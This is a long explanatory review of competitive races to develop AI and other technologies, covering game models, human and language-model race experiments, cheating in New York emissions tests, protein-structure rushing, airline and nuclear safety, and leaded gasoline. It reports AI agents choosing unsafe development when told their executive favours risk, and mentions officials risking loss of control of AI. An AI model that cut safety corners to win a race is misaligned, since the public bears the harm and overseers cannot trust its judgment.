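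Waiting for a rival's trial makes sense for products a company can recall. It doesn't help with a disaster that would leave no survivors to learn from it, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is the better guide for such disasters.

### Whether there is anything to win

These models assume there is a reward for being ahead. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute this in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, which is about the contest between the United States and China. American officials often compare that contest to the space race, which had a clear end when somebody reached the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such endpoint, and that neither country can win in a lasting way unless it conquers or permanently disables the other.

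Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and said little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release gave away the most valuable secret, that the approach worked. Companies also train models on the output of their rivals' models, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that Chinese companies conducted for this purpose through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because rivals can learn from the leader in these ways, moving faster may not widen its lead.

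*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that even a very powerful system may not give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival that is only slightly behind. An AI that could overwhelm a country with today's models might achieve much less against a country that has the previous year's version of the same AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that as training becomes more efficient, followers can reach the frontier with far fewer resources than the leader needed.

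Some technologies are hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. A self-improving AI might also turn a small lead into a large one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but Choi and colleagues list using better AI to build the next AI among the advantages of going first. A company that keeps its best model for internal use also gives rivals less to imitate, though they may still steal it. The four months between o1 and R1 are therefore good evidence of how quickly rivals can match a released model, but weaker evidence for models that companies keep to themselves.

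The lack of a finish line weakens the claim less than the leaks do, because companies can also race just to stay ahead, as the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* do when the hazard is low. Leaks matter because they make a lead less valuable. In the launch example, cutting the early launcher's share from 70 to 55 percent is enough to stop the race, even though the danger is the same.

### When the prize is a mistake

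Firms act on what they believe about the prize, so a mistaken belief can also start a race. Suppose that in the launch example a lone early launcher would actually keep a 55 percent share, so two well-informed firms would wait. If both believe the share is 70 percent, both launch early and get 0.35 instead of 0.40. Neither finds out what a lone early launcher would have kept, so neither discovers the mistake, and each can conclude that it did well not to fall behind.

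One firm's mistake can lead both firms to launch early if the true share is high enough. Suppose the true share is 60 percent and only A thinks it is 70. A launches early regardless of what B does. B knows the true share, but if it expects A to launch early, its best reply is to do the same. If the true share were 55 percent, B would wait even if it expected A to launch early.

Arbel and Tokson describe a similar pattern between countries, in which each side sees the other's investment as aggressive and takes it as further evidence of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that merely worrying that a rival could gain a decisive advantage may lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. Fear of a rival also drove the American effort to build an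 atomic bomb before Germany, which was never close to having one. Some of those who spread the belief in a race also gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies' stake in this story is a reason to check it, though it may still be true.

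Beliefs about danger can lead rivals to slow down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Pausing becomes each state's best choice once it thinks the harm from losing control would be large enough relative to the gain from winning. They argue that this perceived harm is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls. Those show what researchers and the public fear, which may differ from what a government would act on.

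So the mistaken-belief argument leaves the prediction of a harmful race mostly intact, but it undermines a common excuse for racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and companies and countries can likewise rush to build AI when rushing is not in their own interest. She also compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. People who say they must race are usually asking others to bear a risk, and they often add that rivals will never agree to slow down. Both arguments require the incentives to be those of a race, which can't be inferred from the fact that everyone is rushing.

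## How people choose when a rival pulls ahead

The models so far assume that competitors reason correctly from their payoffs, but people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of strangers race each other online for money and recorded how often they took risks to get ahead.

### An experimental race

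Each participant ran an imaginary technology company. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival chose safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

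The winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had done so in half the rounds. Tied players each faced their own risk, and losers faced none.

Under these rules, two players who each stuck to one choice for nine rounds, the expected length of a race, would earn these averages:

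| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair did far better if both players played safe throughout. Each player was still tempted to make one unsafe move, because that was enough to beat a rival who made none. Even at the 90 percent level, one unsafe move in nine rounds carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback and earned about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie. At the 10 percent level there was hardly a dilemma, since two reckless players earned slightly more than two careful ones.

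Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the share of unsafe choices after the first round was 56 percent at both risk levels, and people's choices among the gambles did not predict how unsafely they played.

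The share was higher, at 64 percent, in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Following a rival and falling behind

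After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices made after the first round. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice. The percentages below translate their coefficients for a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either way:

- **The rival's last move (0.607).** If the player had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the chance that the player would choose unsafe next from 50 to about 65 percent.
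- **Position in the race (−0.296 for each step ahead).** If both had just chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the chance from 50 to about 57 percent.
- **The player's first move (0.217).** Having opened with an unsafe choice raised the chance of a later one from 50 to about 55 percent, though this estimate was only marginally significant.

The response to the rival is the best supported of these, appearing in every version of the main analysis that included it. But in the model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the association may therefore come from a pair's whole history together rather than a reaction to the last move.

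The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that this makes players more likely to move unsafely is thin. The coefficient was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). The pattern also reversed when a player had just moved unsafely and the rival had just played safe. In those cases, players were more likely to move unsafely again the further ahead they were. This may be because unsafe moves put people in the lead, so the leaders included many who had favored risk from the start. That could hide a real tendency to play safer when ahead, but the data can't show whether it does.

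The experiment's main limitation is that it had no group that developed its technology without a rival, so there is no way to tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe choices paid more in every round, so people might have made plenty of them even when playing alone. The danger also fell on the player who took the risk, so the experiment left out harm to strangers, which distinguishes a harmful race from an ordinary one. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. That may be good advice, but they varied only the risk, not the competitive pressure.

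If people do match their rivals, they match safe moves as well as risky ones. A safe move by one player made a safe reply more likely, and joint pacing depends on this kind of response.

### The same race between language models

Companies increasingly let AI agents make decisions, so it matters whether those agents would race as people do. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each playing against a copy of itself. The shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds were:

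| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but apparently for different reasons. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each population's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the program's reliance on its inputs when predicting people's choices, but only 7 percent when predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

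The models also played much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Every game Claude Opus 5 played fell into two of them, as did 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's games.

Some AI models also reacted much more sharply to danger than people did. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a theoretical model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe choices 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. People's choices barely changed between the 60 and 90 percent levels. Claude Opus 5 was closer to the theory, almost always choosing the unsafe option at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest.

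Instructions to the models had a larger effect than anything measured in the human players. Telling a model that its company's executive had the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the least, raised its share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. If a company hands such decisions to an AI agent, one careless instruction to be bold may therefore determine how the company behaves in a race. If several rivals used the same model with similar instructions, they might all take the same gamble at once, whereas human managers would have differed.

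Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither shows the steady rise in risk that most of the theoretical models predict as competitors join. But each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

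It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Four of the seven were also small, cheap models. The experiment is better evidence that AI agents can differ from people and from one another than of what any of them would do with a real product.

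### Whether competition weakens good intentions

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, compared competitors with people who had no rival, which neither race experiment did. They invited independent research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior, each with a competing group and a control group. They then randomly assigned 18,123 participants across 45 designs.

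In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and received 10 pence for each. Those in the competing group got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, so lying could help them win. In another design, competitors tried to win £10 at a dull task with sliders. They then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity, and their donation had no effect on who won.

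Competition made behavior worse by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.027 to 0.144). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. If behavior follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave better than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

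The results differed between designs by more than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies across designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment of this kind could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31, so one striking result in either direction is weak evidence about competition in general.

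The 26 designs in which behaving badly helped people win are the most like a race. People did not behave clearly worse in these than in the other 19, although the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The participants also competed for small sums against strangers, unlike, for example, scientists who rush a paper to beat a known rival.

The small average effect is evidence against the idea that competition corrupts people in general. It is weaker evidence against the claim about races, which requires only that the reward for rushing outweigh people's scruples, and a 70 pence bonus is a poor test of that.

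### "Someone else would do it anyway"

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) is the best-known laboratory evidence that competition harms outsiders. In the experiment, people chose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died without the experiment. When people decided alone, 46 percent accepted €10 and let the mouse die. In a market where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20 and the mouse died if they made a deal, 72 percent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less.

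Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had bargained ten times. They separately varied whether people traded in a market and how many decisions they made. In their experiment, taking the money canceled a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many people would do this for 10 francs or less, based on the lowest price each person accepted in any round.

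| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **No market** | 41% | 69% |
| **Market** | 42% | 75% |

The market made no significant difference in either column, but repetition made a large one. Part of the effect of repetition comes from the counting, since ten decisions give a person ten chances to slip. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the share after ten decisions was still 57 percent, with or without a market. They suggest that people may treat one good deed as permission for a later lapse. Companies in a race also face repeated temptation, and with a dangerous technology one lapse may be enough to cause harm.

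A later experiment suggests when markets might erode morals, a possibility Bartling and colleagues leave open. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman repeated the individual decisions as often as the market ones. Each trade canceled a donation for measles vaccines. In the first market, each trader could make only one trade per round, so a trader who held back could prevent some harm. In the second, any trader could supply the whole market, so one person's restraint would prevent none. Sixteen percent of people in the first market tried to make trades that canceled a donation but earned them almost nothing, compared with 83 percent in the second.

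A few ruthless traders taking over the second market can't explain why morals eroded there, because 83 percent of participants joined in. Morals eroded just as much when Ziegler and colleagues filled that market with people of similar, middling scruples and told them so. Participants also traded more when information from earlier sessions led them to expect more trading by others.

People rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all the markets, but in the second they traded anyway. They were swayed by the same reasoning as a firm that joins a race because the race will go on without it. A rule that binds every competitor would remove that excuse, along with the reward for joining.

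## What competition did to quality and safety in other fields

Scientists who hurry to publish first have more at stake than the players in these experiments, because they are competing for jobs and grants and other people rely on their results. Their records are therefore a more realistic test of whether a race lowers standards. But nobody chose at random which scientists would have rivals, so researchers have to rule out other explanations one at a time.

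### Racing to publish the shape of a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps scientists understand diseases and design drugs. Most grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at the crystals, and fit a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more work on the model give a more accurate structure, but the team that publishes first gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether scientists give up accuracy for speed. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require scientists to deposit their structures.

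Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists who may be working on the same protein and cannot see each other's progress. A scientist who works on it for a time *m* expects a payoff of

*e*^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × *C*.

The first factor reduces the value of credit that comes later. *P* is the project's potential, or how much the field would value the answer. *Q* is the quality of the work, which rises with *m* but ever more slowly. *C* is the share of the credit the scientist can expect, which falls as *m* grows because a rival becomes more likely to finish first. A scientist with no rival would keep her full share however long she took, so she would work longer.

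*P* multiplies the whole payoff, so it doesn't directly change the best time to stop. It affects timing indirectly, because important proteins attract more scientists, which makes a rival more likely. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do the hastiest work on the proteins the field cares about most, and that this would not happen without competition.

To test the prediction, Hill and Stein needed four measures:

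- **Potential.** They predicted how often scientists would cite each structure in its first three years, using facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation rankings.
- **Competition.** They counted a race when a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's structure became public.
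- **Speed.** They measured the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, which leaves out the work of growing crystals.
- **Quality.** They combined three scores: the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. The Protein Data Bank calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

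The sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th, among those from ordinary university and company laboratories. About 6 percent of the low-potential projects were in a race, and the high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in one. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen low-potential structure would be better than a randomly chosen high-potential one about 69 percent of the time.

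If careless scientists prefer prominent proteins, that explains at most part of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

Important proteins might also be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only 19 percent of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality should have dropped equally for both on important proteins. It dropped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural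 genomics groups and by 0.39 more than that in the other laboratories.

Hill and Stein prefer this extra drop of roughly 0.4 as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition. The estimate assumes that hidden difficulty rises with importance equally in both groups, which is plausible but uncertain because the structural genomics groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins.

One result fits their explanation less well. Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others but were of almost the same quality (0.018 standard deviations lower, which is not significant). Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and that recorded races are a noisy measure of that threat. But noise should shrink the differences in time and quality by about the same proportion, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. They did find lower quality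 when they instead used the higher frequency of races for human proteins than for those of other species, but this method works only if human proteins differ in quality for no other reason.

A survey experiment avoids these problems, because Hill and Stein randomly assigned what each scientist read. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that a rival team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others that almost certainly nobody was. Among the 309 who completed the survey, those told of a rival said they would take 11 months on average, and the others said 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six that included repeating key experiments and proofreading. A larger survey, with 8,237 responses from several sciences, produced similar results in most fields.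 But fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and people may not admit, even anonymously, that they would skip checks.

### Repairing rushed work

Other scientists can improve a poor structure later. Hill and Stein found that later versions closed about 75 percent of the gap between the first structures and the quality they would have expected from structural genomics groups. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version arrived after 4.1 years. The wait can matter for medicine because about 35 percent of the first structures from ordinary laboratories were too blurry to meet a common rule of thumb for drug design.

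Fixing a poor structure also takes a lot of work, because a scientist usually has to start again with new crystals. Hill and Stein give the example of a structure that a careful scientist could solve well in a year. If she rushes and publishes a worse version after six months, a second scientist may need a full year to produce the good one. The good structure then takes a year and a half of work instead of a year.

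At about $120,000 per structure, such repeats have cost an estimated $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Using other prices per structure widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The upper figures count every repeated structure, including those that improved nothing, so the lower figures are easier to defend. Even the lower figures may be too high, since scientists with better equipment would have redone some careful work anyway.

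Structural biologists once had an informal custom that stopped such races. A team that grew crystals of a protein could usually expect others to leave it alone while it worked out the structure. Teams still competed in the uncertain early stage, where a second team improves the odds of success, but not in the later stage, where patience improves quality. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. More recently, some journals have promised to treat a paper fairly even if a rival has just published the same finding. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a Stanford policy brief on the research, presents this as a way to reduce the reward for being first.

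### Emissions tests in New York

In the other three industries, being first brings no comparable reward. They are evidence for the broader idea that competition or financial pressure lowers standards.

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and gas stations to test vehicle emissions. It also fixes the price of a test, so stations cannot compete on price. Most customers want their cars to pass. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, so a station that fails a car may lose years of repair work.

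*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 through 2010. It compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since about 7 percent of cars failed, this means roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The paper attributes at least 39,000 passes over the four years to competition.

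A detail of the rules suggests that the higher pass rates came from cheating rather than better repairs. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, which also resets several of the car's self-checks to incomplete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer cars were allowed only one. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on the newer ones.

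The differences among customers and stations also fit this explanation. Competition had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. With each additional rival, pass rates rose about four times as much at stations in their first year as at established ones. New stations had few loyal customers and could not attract more by cutting prices.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. If competition caused the rise in pass rates at other stations, extra neighbors should have made no difference to these. But their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra neighbor, a far larger change than the rise at other stations. Crowded areas may therefore differ in ways that the adjustments missed. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge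 that they cannot firmly establish cause, because stations choose where to open.

### Airline profits and accidents

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes, and new carriers entered the market. According to Rose's review of the evidence, many people feared that the industry's good safety record had depended on those controls.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating profit margin the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. For an average airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

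This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. That makes it less likely that the estimate only reflects good managers running airlines that were both profitable and safe.

The link between higher profits and fewer accidents appeared strongest among the smaller airlines in Rose's sample. Each extra percentage point of profit was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents at those airlines, while the largest airlines showed no clear link. Accidents are so rare that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Rose therefore also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents.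 But the largest airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher, and airlines differ in how many of their incidents they report.

Rose measured profits, which can fall because of a recession or expensive fuel as well as competition. Her data show that accident rates continued their long decline after 1978. If competition led some weak airlines to spend less on safety, the effect was too small to reverse that decline.

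BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes earlier findings on airline profits and safety as contradictory, with some studies finding that safety declined as profits rose. Madsen, who conducted the BYU study, thinks the relationship isn't linear.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. Others, as Hausman reported in a 2011 working paper, expected the new owners to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

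In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in several safety measures at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at the others. This removes any trend that all reactors shared, such as better technology, but assumes that safety would have changed in the same way in both groups without the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors, even though they generated more electricity.

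Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, written for a general audience, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. This is the better version to rely on. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later reexamined the study and raised several objections, and Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*.

Other deregulated industries had similar records. *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, from the environmental news site edie, describes a study of American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power. The researchers found no widespread safety lapses caused by deregulation, but they warned that rapid change could create problems during the transition, for example through staff cuts.

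### What separates the cases

Competition or financial pressure seems to have lowered standards in some of these fields and not in others. The table lists the differences that seem most relevant. Two more cases, steamboat boilers and the chemical industry's attempt to regulate itself, appear later with the remedies.

| | Protein structures | Emissions tests | Airlines | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
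| **Result** | Lower quality on competitive projects | More false passes | More accidents after poor profits, but no rise after deregulation | No deterioration |
| **Who can judge quality** | Other specialists | Customers see only the result | Passengers mostly can't | Owners and regulators |
| **Can anyone repair the damage?** | Mostly, at high cost | No | Not after a crash | Only minor faults |
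| **Who bears the harm** | Other scientists and perhaps patients | Everyone who breathes the air | Passengers, crew and the airline | The owner in a shutdown, the public in a major accident |
| **Outside checks** | Automatic quality scores | State audits | Federal safety regulation | Federal safety regulation |

Four cases that differ in so many ways can suggest a pattern but not prove it, so the table is most useful for ruling out simple explanations.

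Standards can fall even when quality is visible. Any specialist can look up a protein structure's quality scores, yet scientists still rushed, presumably because they gained more from being first than from being accurate. Structural genomics groups were judged by the same scores, but the quality of their work fell less on important proteins because, if Hill and Stein are right, they had less to gain from being first. Car owners could see their test results, but many wanted a false pass. Airline passengers, by contrast, want safety but cannot inspect an airline's maintenance. The economist Ian Savage observes that safety is arguably an airline's most important quality, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly.

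Who bears the harm explains the results better. An emissions station gained a customer by passing a dirty car, and other people breathed the exhaust. An airline loses a great deal of money when its plane crashes, as does an owner whose reactor shuts down, so competition can even strengthen their reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for a nuclear disaster, where most of the harm would fall on the public. Such disasters are also too rare to tell from a comparison like Hausman's whether the sales made one more likely.

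Strong federal regulators may also explain why airlines and nuclear plants maintained their standards. Rose suggests that closer supervision of the largest airlines may be one reason their safety depended less on their profits. But New York also supervised its emissions stations. In 2010 the state conducted nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every station, and it revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Competition still appears to have produced false passes, so supervision alone is not enough to maintain standards.

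The best evidence on what makes a check effective comes from emissions testing, where the same stations tested older and newer cars under the same audits. Extra competition made no difference for the newer cars, whose tests were harder to fake. Older cars differ in other ways, so this is not conclusive, but the comparison is closer than one between garages and nuclear plants. Stricter limits alone did not work as well. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing still passed immediately.

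## Why rules arrive after the technology

Companies that introduce a new technology often compete for years before there are any rules for it, unlike the New York garages, which evaded existing rules. Institutional lag is the time between a technology's spread and the arrival of working rules for it. During this lag, the law does not remove what companies gain by rushing, and a company that wins customers then may keep them after the rules arrive.

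### From harm to working rules

Five things usually have to happen before a rule changes what companies do:

1. Harm appears. An explosion is obvious at once, but a slow poison may take decades to show up in people's health.
2. Someone traces the harm to its cause. This is difficult when there are several possible causes, or when the companies hold the evidence.
3. People who want a rule gain enough influence to get one. The companies that profit from a technology have money to spend on defending it, while the victims may be millions of people who each lose a little.
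4. Lawmakers or regulators adopt the rule. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the US House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
5. Officials enforce it. They need staff and reliable tests, and they often have to defend the rule in court first.

These steps mostly happen in order, so the delays add up while the technology keeps spreading. Lawmakers can act on a warning before any harm appears, but then the people asking for a rule have no victims to point to.

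### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the general pattern "cultural lag" in 1922. He distinguished a society's material culture, such as its tools and machines, from the laws, customs and institutions people use to adjust to it. Inventors can combine each new invention with older ones, so material culture changes increasingly fast. Institutions usually adjust later, and the mismatch causes trouble. Ogburn blamed the delay on vested interests, habit, tradition and people's tendency to forget unpleasant things, among other causes.

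He tested the idea on industrial accidents. By about 1870, machines were injuring many American workers, but an injured worker generally had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. States did not begin to adopt workable compensation laws, which paid injured workers regardless of fault, until around 1910, a lag of roughly 40 years.

This measurement depends on a judgment about when a law should have come. The machines and the laws can be dated, but an employer who opposed compensation laws would not have agreed that they belonged in 1870, and so would have seen no lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the concept of lag stayed popular partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. With AI, too, anyone can count the months between a new model and a new law, but whether the gap is too long depends on what goes wrong during it.

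The psychologist Floyd Allport found Ogburn's account of lag brilliant and convincing. But in *Social Change*, his 1924 review of Ogburn's book, he objected that Ogburn treated culture as separate from human action. The word "lag" suggests a natural delay, though someone may be working hard to prolong it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave a different reason for late rules. A technology is easy to change early on, but people don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still taking shape, and that its effects become clear only as people deploy it widely and build it into their economic and social lives, by which time other businesses rely on it.

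Competition makes the second half of the dilemma worse. Collingridge counted it among the things that make a mature technology inflexible, along with scale, long lead times and entrenched positions. A company that is the only one to give up an established technology may lose customers to a competitor that keeps it, like the careful firm in the two-firm example.

Collingridge thought people could still control technology by favoring decisions they could reverse or correct after finding a mistake, rather than by aiming for better forecasts. Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers often cite him but seldom engage with his work in depth, which may be why many readers miss this.

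A serious objection to the dilemma is that it sets too high a standard for knowledge. Nobody can predict a new technology's effects in detail, but people often know enough to be careful. They may know, for example, that one of its ingredients is poisonous. If they go ahead anyway, ignorance is a poor explanation for the lack of rules.

### Leaded gasoline

In 1921, Thomas Midgley, a General Motors researcher, discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline stops engines from knocking. Lead was already well known to be poisonous. According to Kovarik's *Timeline* of leaded gasoline, American doctors were diagnosing lead poisoning in children by 1887, and France, Belgium and Austria banned white-lead paint indoors in 1909. EBSCO's *Leaded gasoline ban* reports that Midgley and his coworkers developed symptoms of lead poisoning, and that scientists began warning about the additive in 1922.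 It went on sale to drivers in 1923.

In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey became violently delirious. A timeline in The Nation lists five deaths, while The Conversation reports six, plus 11 more around the same time at General Motors and DuPont plants. A Standard Oil spokesman told reporters that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest." General Motors' own medical committee wrote a highly cautionary report that year, but Irénée du Pont was "not disturbed" by it.

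Officials moved quickly at first. New York's Board of Health banned the fuel before the end of 1924, and Standard Oil suspended sales in New Jersey. But that year the federal Bureau of Mines published a study that found the fuel safe. The companies asked the Surgeon General to hold public hearings. Ethyl, the firm General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, withdrew it from sale until the hearings.

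In May 1925, the US Public Health Service held a conference to decide "whether or not there is a public health question" in leaded gasoline, according to the title of its *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the conference that lead was as serious a menace as infectious disease. He also anticipated the dilemma that Collingridge described 55 years later. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes his prediction that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded gasoline would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed.

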